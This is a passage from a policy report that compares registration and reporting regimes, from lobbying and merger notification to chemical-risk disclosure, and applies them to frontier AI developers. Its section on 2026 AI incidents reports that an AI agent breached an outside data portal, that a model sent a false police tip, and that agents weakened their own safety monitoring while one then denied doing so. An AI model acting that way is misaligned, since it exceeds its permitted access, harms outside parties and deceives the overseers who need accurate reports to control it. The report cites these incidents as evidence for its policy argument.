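Only insiders may know about an unreleased model, as with a secret foreign client. But the Justice Department has to look for foreign agents among a great many firms and individuals, while an AI regulator may have only ten or so companies to watch. Those companies would all hear if a rival were prosecuted, so a single case could strongly deter the others. The deterrent would be weaker if the regulator seemed able to find unreleased models only by luck.

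### Lobbyists

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms to register each client that pays them more than a threshold amount, currently $3,500 a quarter, and to report on that client's lobbying every quarter. The Act does not count people as lobbyists if they spend less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying. A consultant who works 400 hours for a client in a quarter could therefore spend 79 of them lobbying Congress without counting as a lobbyist.

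The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checks compliance every year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), it interviewed lobbyists and examined the documents behind a random sample of 101 quarterly reports, from a population it put at 71,497. In an estimated 94% of reports, lobbyists could document the income or expenses, and in 80% they could document the names of everyone who had lobbied. About 22% of reports may have failed to disclose lobbyists' earlier government jobs.

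The auditors drew the sample from reports that lobbyists had filed, so it could not include anyone who never registered. GAO acknowledges that the law does not require it to look for such people, or to check whether a report covers all the lobbying that took place. Roll Call's *GAO Report on Lobbying* (2014) made the same criticism of an earlier audit. The yearly figures are good evidence of how accurate the filed reports are, but they provide almost no evidence of how much lobbying goes unreported.

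The auditors were better able to find omissions in lobbyists' reports of political donations, because they could check these against Federal Election Commission records that did not depend on what the lobbyists disclosed. They checked 160 reports and estimated that 7% of such reports left out at least one donation.

To look for unregistered lobbying, the political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas (*Revolving Door Lobbying*, 2017) checked a sample of people from a commercial directory of Washington's lobbying industry against the official register. They found roughly one unregistered person for every registered lobbyist.

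Many of the unregistered people probably stay under the 20% line, and some may advise clients on politics without contacting officials, so the estimate does not mean that half of Washington's lobbyists break the law. But the directory would also miss people who avoid publicity. The estimate is much better evidence that the register gives an incomplete picture of the industry than that any particular person should be on it.

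### When registering became more costly

Congress tightened the lobbying rules in 2007, after a corruption scandal involving the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. Registered lobbyists had to report every quarter instead of twice a year and disclose political donations, and they faced heavier penalties. In 2009 President Obama also restricted the appointment of recently registered lobbyists to government jobs, which gave anyone who hoped to work in the administration a good reason to leave the register.

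The number of registered lobbyists fell from almost 15,000 in 2007 to about 12,000 in 2013, according to the Center for Responsive Politics, a research group that tracks money in politics. The group also found that nearly half of the people who had reported lobbying in 2011 but not in 2012 still worked for the same employer. Some may have changed their duties, but others had probably kept doing much the same work while staying below the 20% threshold.

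The timing fits the view that burdens tied to registration drive people away, but doesn't prove it. The financial crisis cut many clients' budgets, and demand for lobbying would have fallen after Congress finished its large health and banking laws in 2010. Some people may also have registered unnecessarily before 2007 and left the register when mistakes became more expensive.

Enforcement mostly deals with people who have already registered. When lobbyists miss a report, congressional officials refer them to federal prosecutors, who write, phone or email to ask for it. GAO counted 12,391 such referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025, and in about 46% of them the lobbyist had filed the report by December 2025. Many of the others concerned people who no longer lobbied for the firm named in the referral.

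A frontier AI developer could argue that an internal model needn't be registered because its staff use it mainly for research. This resembles a lobbyist leaving a register by cutting their lobbying hours, although the developer itself is already well known and couldn't leave its industry's register that way. As with lobbying, the company would hold the records showing how people divided their time.

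### Company owners

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to stop criminals from hiding money in anonymous companies. It required most small companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, who owned at least 25% of them or otherwise controlled them. Large companies with employees and offices in the United States were exempt because they are harder to use as shell companies.

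FinCEN estimated from state records of company formation that about 32.6 million companies would have to file in the first year. Companies that existed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to file. By early December 2024, when a federal court in Texas blocked the law nationwide, FinCEN had received roughly 10 million reports, about 31% of the number it expected.

The other 69% had not necessarily broken the law, because most companies still had four weeks left. But companies had filed 10 million reports in eleven months, or about 900,000 a month, and more than 22 million companies would have had to file in the final month. Even with a large rush before the deadline, millions would probably have missed it. Filing was free and a simple report took little time, so expense and effort are unlikely to be the main reasons so many had not filed. Many owners of small firms had probably never heard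 of the rule, and others were waiting for the courts.

This register had an advantage over the one for foreign agents because states already held lists of companies. FinCEN could in principle compare those lists with its own and write to every company missing from its own, but the state lists did not show which companies qualified for one of the 23 exemptions. FinCEN also kept its database closed to the public, so journalists and banks could not easily help it find missing companies.

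The courts allowed the rule to resume in February 2025, but the Treasury decided not to enforce it against American companies. In March FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. The exemption removed nearly all the companies on which the estimate was based. It also made the law easy to avoid, because a foreign criminal could own an American company instead.

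A register of frontier developers should not have this problem of scale, because an official could telephone every company on New York's list in a morning and write to every plausible newcomer. The companies also have lawyers who follow new legislation, so one that fails to file is much less likely to be unaware of the duty than a family business with a holding company was.

### San Francisco's short-term rentals

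Short-term rentals provide the clearest evidence on gatekeepers, because San Francisco had a register before online platforms had to enforce it. From February 2015 the city let residents rent out their homes for short stays if they registered. Hosts had to live in the home for most of the year, carry insurance and pay hotel tax. They could rent it out while they were away for up to 90 nights a year.

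City analysts compared the register with public listings on Airbnb, the largest platform. In 2016 they counted about 7,000 hosts, of whom fewer than 1,700 had registered. Identifying the unregistered hosts was much harder than counting them, because a listing typically showed a first name and an approximate location. An inspector had to work out the address before checking it against the register.

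The city then made the platforms liable if they took fees for booking unregistered homes. Airbnb and a rival, HomeAway, fought the rule in court but settled in 2017. They agreed to collect hosts' registration details and remove unregistered listings by January 2018. Airbnb's listings fell by about half.

The platforms' checks are the most likely cause of the fall in listings, since the register and its main conditions stayed much the same. The number of homes leaving the market was probably smaller than the fall, because some of the removed listings had attracted few or no guests and some hosts switched to stays of at least 30 days, which did not require registration.

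### New York City's Local Law 18

New York City went further with Local Law 18, which it began to enforce in September 2023. A host offering stays under 30 days must register with the city, and a platform may not process a booking until it has checked the registration against the city's system. A platform that breaks this rule can owe up to $1,500 for each booking. The check makes it much harder for hosts to invent a registration number or copy one from another home, which is easier where the rules only require them to display a number.

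The city already banned most short rentals of whole apartments. Hosts generally had to stay in the home with their guests and could take no more than two at a time. When enforcement began, the city had received about 3,800 applications and approved fewer than 300.

Inside Airbnb, a project that collects data from the platform's public pages, counted about 22,000 short-term listings shortly before enforcement and a little over 3,000 soon afterwards, a fall of about 85%. Most of the hosts whose listings disappeared had not registered, and many could not lawfully have done so because they were renting out whole apartments. The platforms' checks therefore did more to enforce an old ban than to persuade hosts to register.

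Many of the listings stayed on Airbnb with a new minimum stay of 30 nights. Some of these hosts presumably found long-term tenants or travelling workers, while others may have left the listing up without getting many bookings. Journalists also found people offering short stays through Facebook, Craigslist and smaller websites, and bookings rose in nearby parts of New Jersey. The evidence shows a very large fall on Airbnb and some movement elsewhere, but nobody seems to have a reliable count of the private deals, so it is unclear how much illegal renting remains.

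### Why the gatekeepers made such a difference

Platforms could get hosts to register when fines had not, because losing bookings can cost a host far more than the expected fine. For example, if a host earns $20,000 a year from short stays and the city has a 5% chance of catching an unregistered host and imposing a $5,000 fine, the expected fine is $250. Once the platform refuses unregistered bookings, the host loses the full $20,000, or $14,000 if Facebook and Craigslist replace 30% of the income.

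Medical journals have had a similar effect. In 2005, leading journals began refusing articles about unregistered clinical trials, and registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73% between May and October, according to Zarin, Tse and Ide, who ran the site. Researchers who wanted to publish had no easy substitute for a major journal.

Gatekeepers do not always have a reason to help. Airbnb earned fees from unregistered hosts and sued both cities before complying. The rules worked because the cities could punish Airbnb, which was large and easy to find, instead of pursuing thousands of hosts. A gatekeeper also needs a quick way to check registrations and a clear rule about whom it must refuse.

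| Register | Does registering bring new burdens? | Can outsiders see who is missing? | Does a gatekeeper check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign agents | Regular reports, inspections and publicity about clients | Rarely | No |
| Lobbyists | Quarterly reports, donation reports and, from 2009, limits on government jobs | Partly, by using directories | No |
| Company owners | Few beyond keeping the entry up to date | Partly, by using state records, but not from the closed database | No |
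| San Francisco hosts | Taxes, insurance and limits on rentals | Yes, but addresses are hard to find | From 2018 |
| New York City hosts | Strict limits on who can rent and how | Yes, but addresses are hard to find | From 2023 |
| Frontier AI developers | Few, if the safety duties apply anyway | Yes, for the leading companies | Not at present |
| Unreleased AI models | Depends on the law | Rarely | Not at present |

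The burdens of registering do not fully explain who registers. Company owners faced fewer continuing duties than foreign agents, yet most had still not filed a month before the deadline. Some people register to get a benefit, as many small British businesses do to reclaim VAT. But when registration brings restrictions that people can escape by leaving the register, as it did for lobbyists who wanted government jobs, some are likely to leave. This is a good reason not to make an AI developer's safety duties depend on registration.

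Being able to see unregistered activity helps only if someone acts on it. In San Francisco, thousands of unregistered hosts advertised openly for nearly three years. An AI regulator is in a better position with a released model, because it knows the company's name and address as soon as it sees the product. With an internal model, its position is closer to that of the Justice Department, which learns about many foreign agents only when they file, someone informs on them, or an unrelated investigation turns up a contract.

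A gatekeeper for AI would also be harder to find than one for rentals. Most hosts depend on a few platforms for guests, whereas a large AI developer can sell access to its models through its own website. App stores and cloud companies that resell models could refuse unregistered ones. Such a refusal might matter a great deal to a small developer, but it would matter less to a company with hundreds of millions of direct users, and it would have no effect on a model with no outside customers.

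Cloud companies could check registration earlier, when a developer rents chips for training, although this would miss developers that own their data centres. Some cloud companies are also major investors in the developers they would check. Like Airbnb, cloud companies would lose money by turning a customer away, so they would need to face penalties of their own.

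## Evidence from duties that apply without registration

Most legal duties apply without registration, so officials have to learn about breaches in other ways. American merger control shows how much advance notice affects enforcement. In 2001 Congress stopped requiring notice of many smaller mergers but left the ban on harmful ones unchanged, so researchers could compare enforcement before and after the change.

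### Smaller mergers after 2001

Before 1976, American companies could merge without telling the government first. Some rivals combined their operations quickly and quietly, because courts find it hard to separate two businesses once they have merged. When El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival, the government's challenge took 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court, according to *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019). The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore required companies to notify the government of larger deals and wait before completing them.

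*Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains that small deals are exempt from notification because they are assumed to seldom harm competition. The exemption originally covered deals below about $10 million to $15 million, and the 2001 amendment raised the threshold to $50 million. The authorities could still challenge a smaller deal even if nobody had notified them of it.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, studied about 57,000 mergers between 1994 and 2011. He compared deals that the amendment exempted with larger deals that needed notice throughout. The yearly averages come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018):

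| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt deals: notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt deals: mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Newly exempt deals: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Larger deals: mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Larger deals: investigations | 286 | 250 |

The authorities investigated about 7.5% of the smaller deals before the amendment and about 0.8% afterwards, while the share for larger deals barely changed. Part of the count is an estimate, because Wollmann had figures on investigations outside the notification system only from the Justice Department and doubled them to allow for the other antitrust authority, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The estimate is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 90%.

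The total number of smaller mergers also fell, so a simple count would not show whether the amendment had encouraged any. Wollmann therefore looked at how mergers between companies in the same industry changed relative to other mergers, and made the same comparison for larger deals:

effect = (rival − other) for newly exempt deals − (rival − other) for larger deals

Here "rival" and "other" are the changes in the number of each kind of merger, measured in logarithms. Without deals worth more than $150 million, the two brackets are 0.183 and −0.007, so the effect is 0.190, an increase of about 21% in mergers between rivals. Wollmann's main estimate is 324 extra mergers between rivals a year, which falls to about 240 when he leaves out the largest deals or the software industry. He concludes that the prospect of scrutiny had previously stopped many rivals from attempting to merge.

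Wollmann acknowledges that the study can't show whether the extra mergers did more harm than good. Stapp adds that the industry categories are far broader than real markets. For example, a funeral home in Ohio and one in Texas are in the same industry but do not compete. Some companies may also have merged because the process had become cheaper and more predictable. Lower filing costs would have encouraged all kinds of merger, so they do not easily explain a rise concentrated among rivals. However, rivals also escaped the risk of having to defend a harmless deal, which could explain such a rise. A newer study of the same change, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, also finds a shift towards deals within the same industry, but with sharp differences between goods and services.

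Companies seem to have become more secretive too. Lawyers warned clients that announcing an exempt deal could alert the authorities to it. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), examined more than 123,000 deals and found that the number without a published price rose by nearly 50% after 2001 relative to the number with one.

He could sometimes work out a missing price from the buyer's accounts. If a company spent $60 million on two acquisitions in a year and had announced one for $25 million, the other must have cost about $35 million. Most of the missing prices fell between about $10 million and $100 million, so most of these deals would have needed notice under the original Act. Companies apparently disclosed less to the public once they no longer had to notify officials.

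### Dialysis clinics and anaesthetists

Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis provides stronger evidence of harm. Patients need treatment several times a week and use clinics near home, so a company can eliminate local competition by buying a single clinic for a few million dollars. Medicare, the public insurance programme, sets most prices, and clinics compete mainly on quality.

Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* covers about 4,000 changes in clinic ownership from 1996 to 2017, about half of which required notice. It measures how much each deal would concentrate the local market by multiplying the two companies' percentage shares and doubling the result. A merger of two companies scores 200 (2 × 10 × 10) in a market of ten equal companies and about 2,200 in a market of three equal companies.

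The authorities made companies sell clinics in close to 90% of notified deals that would have left a market highly concentrated. The rate was near zero for exempt deals, even those that created a monopoly. After exempt deals that greatly increased concentration, the survival rate, adjusted for patients' health, fell two percentage points from 86%, and the hospitalisation rate rose four points from 64%.

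Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis deal would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits, mostly from longer lives, and cost the government $10 million. The estimate depends on a model of how clinics and officials would have behaved, and it leaves out the companies' costs. But if companies had made about 2,000 more filings at $50,000 each, they would have spent $100 million, less than a twentieth of the estimated benefit.

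The authorities can sometimes act against an unreported deal much later. The Becker Friedman Institute describes how US Anesthesia Partners bought medical practices in Houston through deals that were exempt from notification. Prices rose substantially after each one. The FTC sued in 2023, after the company had repeated the strategy in Dallas and Austin. The law still applied to the unreported deals, as supporters of automatic duties would expect, but by then people had paid higher prices for years.

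For AI, this evidence supports having developers notify an authority about particular models and events more than it supports keeping a list of companies. The EU's notice of each large model resembles merger notification, while New York's disclosure statement doesn't include the kind of information that merger officials were missing. An AI regulator could also question every leading developer. The FTC did something similar in 2020, when it ordered the five largest technology companies to list a decade of acquisitions and learned of many unreported deals.

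### Data protection without general notification

The EU removed a notification duty from its data protection law because it thought the benefit was too small. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 had required organisations to notify a national authority before processing personal data by computer, unless an exemption applied. The authorities kept public registers of these notices. An organisation that failed to notify still had to process data fairly, keep it accurate and protect it. The Directive therefore combined automatic duties with a filing requirement, much as New York's AI law does.

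The European Commission's first report on the Directive, in 2003, found "very patchy compliance" among the organisations that controlled data. The Commission thought some of them were reluctant to change their practices when the risk of getting caught seemed low. It also found that enforcement lacked resources. The finding on compliance covered the whole Directive, so it does not measure how many organisations failed to notify. But it suggests that a duty to notify and a public register had not been enough to make organisations follow the other rules.

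The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, ended the general duty to notify because, according to Recital 89 of its preamble, notification created administrative and financial burdens but "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". The Commission had estimated that ending the duty would save businesses about €130 million a year.

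Organisations now keep their own records instead. The records must describe why an organisation uses personal data, whose data it holds, who receives the data and, where possible, how long it will keep the data and how it protects it. The authority can demand the records at any time, but it has to know which organisations to ask. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt from some of this record-keeping.

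The GDPR still requires organisations to notify the authority in some higher-risk situations. An organisation planning high-risk processing must assess it first, and must consult the authority if it cannot reduce the risk enough. Any organisation must also report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A hospital that loses patient files, for example, must usually report the loss. A shop with an ordinary customer list may never need to contact the authority.

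There is little evidence on whether this change improved protection. The GDPR also brought much larger fines and stronger individual rights, so a study comparing the years before and after 2018 would measure all the changes together. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that the number of outside technology suppliers that websites used for European visitors fell by 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect. This probably meant less sharing of personal data, but the overall fall had disappeared by the end of 2018. The study doesn't test whether keeping notification would have worked better or worse.

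Data protection and merger control probably differ mainly in what officials could do with a notice. A merger notice described a specific deal and arrived early enough for officials to stop it. Data protection authorities received routine forms from a huge number of organisations, most of which posed little risk. A notice about a large training run for frontier AI seems closer to a merger notice, as long as officials have the staff to read it and some power to respond.

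### Chemical risks and the 1991 amnesty

Section 8(e) of America's Toxic Substances Control Act imposes an automatic reporting duty on anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If they obtain information that "reasonably supports" the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk, they must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless they know that the agency already has the information. EPA's filing to renew the reporting scheme, *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, describes section 8(e) as "self-activating". The duty took effect on 1 January 1977 without any further rule or enrolment.

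The duty covers evidence of danger even if nobody has been hurt. A company that finds tumours in laboratory rats may have to report them, even for a chemical still in development. But without an outside record of the tests run, the agency can't easily tell which results companies haven't reported.

By 1991 EPA suspected that many companies were not reporting results they should have. It had found that some were wrongly discounting serious results by weighing them against other evidence before deciding whether to report. Companies complained that the penalties were so high that they discouraged anyone from searching old files. EPA responded with a one-time offer in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). Companies had three months to sign up, then 180 days to search their records and submit what they should have reported.

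A participating company agreed to pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to a total of $1 million. A company with only animal studies would reach the limit with its 167th and could submit the rest at no extra cost. If it had 400, it would pay $1 million instead of $2.4 million. The limit therefore encouraged companies with the largest backlogs to submit everything they had.

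The offer was not a full amnesty, because companies still paid and each study counted as a violation. Under the agency's original terms, each submission would also count as an earlier offence if the company broke the rule again. A revised notice from the EPA (1991) softened this in April by counting all of a company's submissions as a single earlier violation. Companies faced the normal penalties for any reportable study they withheld.

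The journalist Dan Fagin told Multinational Monitor that companies submitted more than 10,000 studies, and *Unreasonable Risk*, a summary of a book on the chemical industry, gives the same figure. The two accounts may well share a source, so they don't independently confirm the number. The agency reports that 123 participating companies had settled by 1996 and that it received 25,222 initial notices between 1977 and mid-December 2025, including those from the programme. If each study arrived as a separate notice, about 40% of those notices came from the programme.

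After fourteen years of an automatic duty, a large amount of information had clearly gone unreported. The total does not measure deliberate concealment, because some companies had misunderstood the rule and others may have submitted studies they were unsure they had to report. It also excludes anything withheld by companies that did not take part. The programme did not end late reporting. AI Analytics' *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company*, a copy of an EPA case record, describes 176 submissions of inhalation studies that the company began making in July 2006. DuPont classed 57 of them as section 8(e) reports.

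A later EPA campaign on water pollutants called nitrates provides a clearer measure of improvement. Nearly 600 companies agreed to audit more than 1,000 facilities and pay penalties of just over $1.4 million in total, or about $2,400 per company. The share of nitrate compounds reported rose from 60% to 98%, according to EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results*. To calculate those percentages, the agency needed an estimate of what companies should have reported, and section 8(e) provides no such estimate.

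These campaigns suggest that an authority can recover missing reports by offering moderate penalties and threatening larger ones, as Kaplow and Shavell's analysis predicts. An AI regulator could invite developers to search their logs for past incidents on similar terms. It would still need a credible way to find incidents they withheld, or mainly the developers most willing to cooperate would accept the offer.

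It would also need enough staff to handle the reports. The Intercept (2021) found that the EPA had received at least 1,240 reports of substantial chemical risks since January 2019 but had put only one on its public website. The agency had posted 569 in 2018. The EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices and passed 920 of them to other parts of the agency. The companies that sent the notices had reported as the law required, but reports do little to protect the public if nobody reads them.

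### AI incidents in 2026

Section 8(e) covers evidence of a risk, whereas the American AI laws mostly cover only serious harm that has already occurred. Several incidents in 2026 show how much this difference matters.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

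OpenAI probably had no duty to report the breach under either California's or New York's law. California's SB 53 was already in force. It requires a report when a model contributes to catastrophic harm, when theft of a model's weights or loss of control causes death or injury, or when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A breach with minor effects probably meets none of these conditions. New York's law defines reportable incidents in much the same way and does not apply until 2027.

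The EU comes somewhat closer to covering it. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which include serious harm to health, property or the environment and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice for model providers adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models. It is unclear whether a breach with minor effects outside Europe would count, and any report would go to the EU's AI Office, not the Australian government.

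Australia also has a data breach law, but the main duty falls on the organisation that holds the personal information. If the breach was likely to cause serious harm, the portal's operator might have had to report it. The operator could not report a breach it did not know about, and the law does not generally require an intruder to notify the organisation.

In the second incident, in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

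Again, SB 53 probably required no report, since the tip apparently caused no injury. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may be below the 10^26 threshold. Even for incidents it covers, the law puts little pressure on developers to look for them promptly, because California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery. A developer that took 60 days to discover a problem could report it on day 75 and still comply.

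A third case comes closer to the legal definition. In October, OpenAI described two instances in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that this could be "benign" over-persistence. California would require a report only if the agent used deception to get around the monitoring and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI must first make that judgement itself, and it has a reason to prefer the harmless explanation.

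| Incident | Did California require a report? | What went wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal breach | Probably not | The law did not cover it, and the government learned of it months later. |
| False police tip | Probably not | The law did not cover it, and the developer was slow to detect and disclose it. |
| Weakened monitoring | Possibly | The public can't tell whether OpenAI owed a report or filed one. |

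None of these is a proven case of a developer failing to file a report required by an AI law. Registration would not have helped much, because both companies were already well known. The federal FRONTIER Act's broader definition of an incident might have covered the Medicare breach if the agent ran on a frontier model, but the report would have gone to American officials. To address Australia's complaint, a law would also have to require developers to tell the owner of the affected system.

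If a broader definition required developers to report every time an agent ignored an instruction, an authority could soon have a backlog like the EPA's. A narrower rule could cover unauthorised access to outside systems and attempts to disable monitoring, whether or not anyone was hurt. Those events are serious enough to deserve attention, and developers would not have to predict a catastrophe to decide whether to report them.

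There appears to be no official count of AI incident reports yet. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish anonymous summaries until 2027. The best available figures come from developers. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October. That total includes only cases that OpenAI noticed and chose to publish, so it can't show how many incidents the law required OpenAI to report. If California's first summary contains very few incidents, the law's narrow definition of an incident may be as likely an explanation as good behaviour or concealment.

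## Rules that join automatic duties to a register

European telecoms law and American investment law both impose duties on everyone in the business and require most of them to identify themselves.

### Telecoms companies in the European Union

A company that wants to sell broadband or phone calls in the EU does not need an official's approval to start. It operates under a "general authorisation", a set of standard conditions that bind every provider, for example on consumer protection and network security. Under Article 12 of the EU's telecoms code, a country may require the company to notify the authorities but may not make it wait for a decision. Companies still need individual permission to use scarce resources such as radio frequencies.

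The code also limits the questions on the form. BEREC (2024), the body of European telecoms regulators, explained that the list of permitted questions is exhaustive, so officials cannot easily turn a notice into an application by gradually adding questions. New York, by contrast, appears to let its office add questions to the disclosure statement.

Denmark and France do not require notification. France dropped the requirement in 2021 and keeps no national register, so its regulator learns about companies when they deal with it for other reasons, such as applying for scarce resources like radio frequencies. That works for companies that need something from the regulator, but AI developers don't need radio frequencies, so an AI regulator that copied France might never learn about them.

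The EU's shared database held 65,397 entries for networks and services in November 2024. Spain had 13,364 of them and Germany, a much larger market, had 8,377, so national regulators probably count services differently. Austria sent updates only once a year, and BEREC recommended sending them at least every two months.

*Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) gives companies that notify a small benefit. Within a week, they can obtain an official declaration that confirms they have notified and explains their right to apply to install equipment. A company that wants to lay cable under a street can show the declaration to the town council. An AI regulator could issue a similar certificate for developers to show to customers.

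The European Commission now wants to make notification the default throughout the EU. It has proposed a "single passport", under which a company would notify one country's regulator, and that regulator would do most of the enforcement in the other countries. BEREC (2026) objected that companies would choose whichever regulator was most convenient for them. It suggested a single online form that goes to every country concerned, while each country would still enforce the rules on its own territory. American states could share such a form for AI developers.

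BEREC also wrote that companies had never considered notification a burden. But its 2024 opinion describes countries that require the national language, a national digital identity or a local representative. The burden seems to come from these differing requirements rather than from the notice itself. According to the proposal's text, published by the Council of the EU, differing national conditions raise companies' costs.

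### Investment advisers in the United States

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 forbids all investment advisers, registered or not, from defrauding clients. Larger advisers generally must also register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), keep prescribed records and allow inspections. If an adviser secretly takes commissions for recommending a bad fund, the SEC can sue even if the adviser is unregistered. If the adviser is registered, inspectors may find the payments in its books before any client complains.

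The SEC applies many of its rules for advisers, including those on record-keeping, to any adviser "registered or required to be registered", so an adviser can't escape them by failing to register. In practice, an adviser that fails to register still avoids inspections until the SEC finds it.

An adviser that manages only private funds, with less than $150 million in the United States, doesn't have to register with the SEC but must still file a shortened version of the registration form. The SEC can therefore see who is claiming the exemption.

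The American scheme is closer to a licence than the European one is. The SEC has 45 days to accept an application or begin proceedings to refuse it, for instance because the applicant has a fraud conviction.

### Duties, listing and fines

The SEC's phrase would also work in an AI law, because safety duties for every developer "registered or required to be registered" would apply even to one that should have registered but didn't. This would mainly burden developers near the threshold, which would need official advice on whether the law covers them.

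A developer that failed to register would still be missing from the public list, which would mislead customers who checked it. The law could let officials add the developer, much as the European Commission can designate a model. Officials may sometimes list the wrong company, so the law should give a listed company perhaps 14 days to object and a right of appeal. It should also specify that the duties began when the developer met the definition, whatever the date of the listing.

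The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, relies much more on officials. The Secretary of Commerce would set thresholds and designate the developers that must report dangerous behaviour or capabilities within seven days. If officials designated developers by name and took two years to designate a new one, that developer would not have to report during those two years. Officials could avoid this gap by designating every developer above a threshold.

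Fines for not registering need to be high enough that avoiding registration costs more, on average, than registering. Suppose a registered developer spends $100,000 a year on paperwork and pays $500,000 a year as its share of the agency's costs. If an unregistered developer has a 15% chance of getting caught, and would then owe the missed share plus the fine, the fine must be at least $3.5 million a year, or about $9,600 a day. On these assumptions, New York's $1,000 a day is far too low, while a rate like the FRONTIER Act's $10,000 a day would be just enough.

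A fine that high would be harsh on a company that renewed ten days late. For developers already on the list, the law could start the fine 30 days after a written reminder, while a developer that had never filed would owe it from the first day.

An AI law could bring in late filers, as the EPA did with chemical companies in 1991, by setting a low penalty for a developer that files before the agency contacts it. Raising that penalty with each month of delay would discourage waiting.

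Moran's bill would protect the contents of incident reports instead. Governments could not use a report to regulate the developer or bring a case against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. They could still use the report to respond to a public danger, and could prove wrongdoing from information they obtained independently. A developer might therefore report a damaging fact early and later argue that the evidence against it came from the report. Reducing the penalty for late filing avoids that argument.

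### Cloud providers, customers and employees

Fines do little to deter a developer that nobody can find, but rental platforms showed how much a gatekeeper can help. An AI law could require a cloud provider to check the register before selling any customer enough computing for 10^25 operations within 90 days. At the chip speed in the earlier example, that means about 2,600 Nvidia H100s running for all 90 days. An unregistered customer would have to declare that the law did not cover it.

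Such a check would add paperwork for universities and companies that rent large numbers of chips for other work. Providers might also turn away lawful customers out of caution, so the law should protect any provider that relied in good faith on a declaration. Large customers could check the register too. Government departments, for example, could agree to buy models only from listed developers, although a small developer might then lose a contract over a clerical mistake.

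Customers cannot check whether a model is on the register if a company only uses it internally, so the law also needs to protect whistleblowers. It should protect employees and contractors who reasonably believe that a developer or model is missing from the register, even if they are wrong. Some tips will waste officials' time or reveal trade secrets, so the law would need to provide a secure channel for receiving tips.

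Rewards could bring more tips. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. At New York's daily rate, a developer would have to stay unlisted for nearly three years to be fined that much.

### The contents of the form

A long form discourages companies from filing and gives them more chances to make mistakes. Six items would probably be enough for AI: the developer's name, its owners, a contact person, the name of each frontier model, its estimated training compute and the date training began. Like the telecoms code, the law could stop the agency from adding questions. But if compute became a poor measure of risk, officials could not ask for a better one until the legislature changed the law.

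Some of these items should be confidential. A developer that fears publicity may file vague information or fight the law in court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI called a law requiring summaries of training data a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A register could publish the names of developers and released models, but keep compute figures, contacts and unreleased models private.

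Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes. As a compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would let developers black out sensitive passages in the safety documents they publish, but they would have to describe and justify each kind of redaction, keep the hidden text for at least five years and send officials a complete copy.

A company that wrongly claims an exemption will not appear on an ordinary register. The EU addresses this by registering exempted high-risk systems, and the SEC by collecting reports from exempt advisers. An AI law could require a one-page notice from any company with revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 5 × 10^25 operations but considers itself below the 10^26 threshold. Some companies that owe no other duties would have to file, and the notice would be useful only if an official read it and asked about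 doubtful cases.

### Registration and self-incrimination

A developer that registers late reveals that it should have registered earlier. Americans have sometimes escaped punishment for not registering because doing so would have exposed wrongdoing in a similar way. *Marchetti v. United States* (1968) concerned a federal law that required people who took bets to register and pay a tax, although nearly every state banned most gambling. Registering would have given prosecutors evidence of a crime. The US Supreme Court held that the government could not punish Marchetti for not registering if he invoked the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in criminal cases.

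On the same day, in *Haynes v. United States*, the Court reached the same result for a man with an unregistered sawn-off shotgun. The registration rule applied mainly to people who had already broken another part of the gun law, so registering nearly amounted to confessing. Congress then barred prosecutors from using registration information against gun owners in cases about earlier or simultaneous offences. The Court upheld the revised law in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

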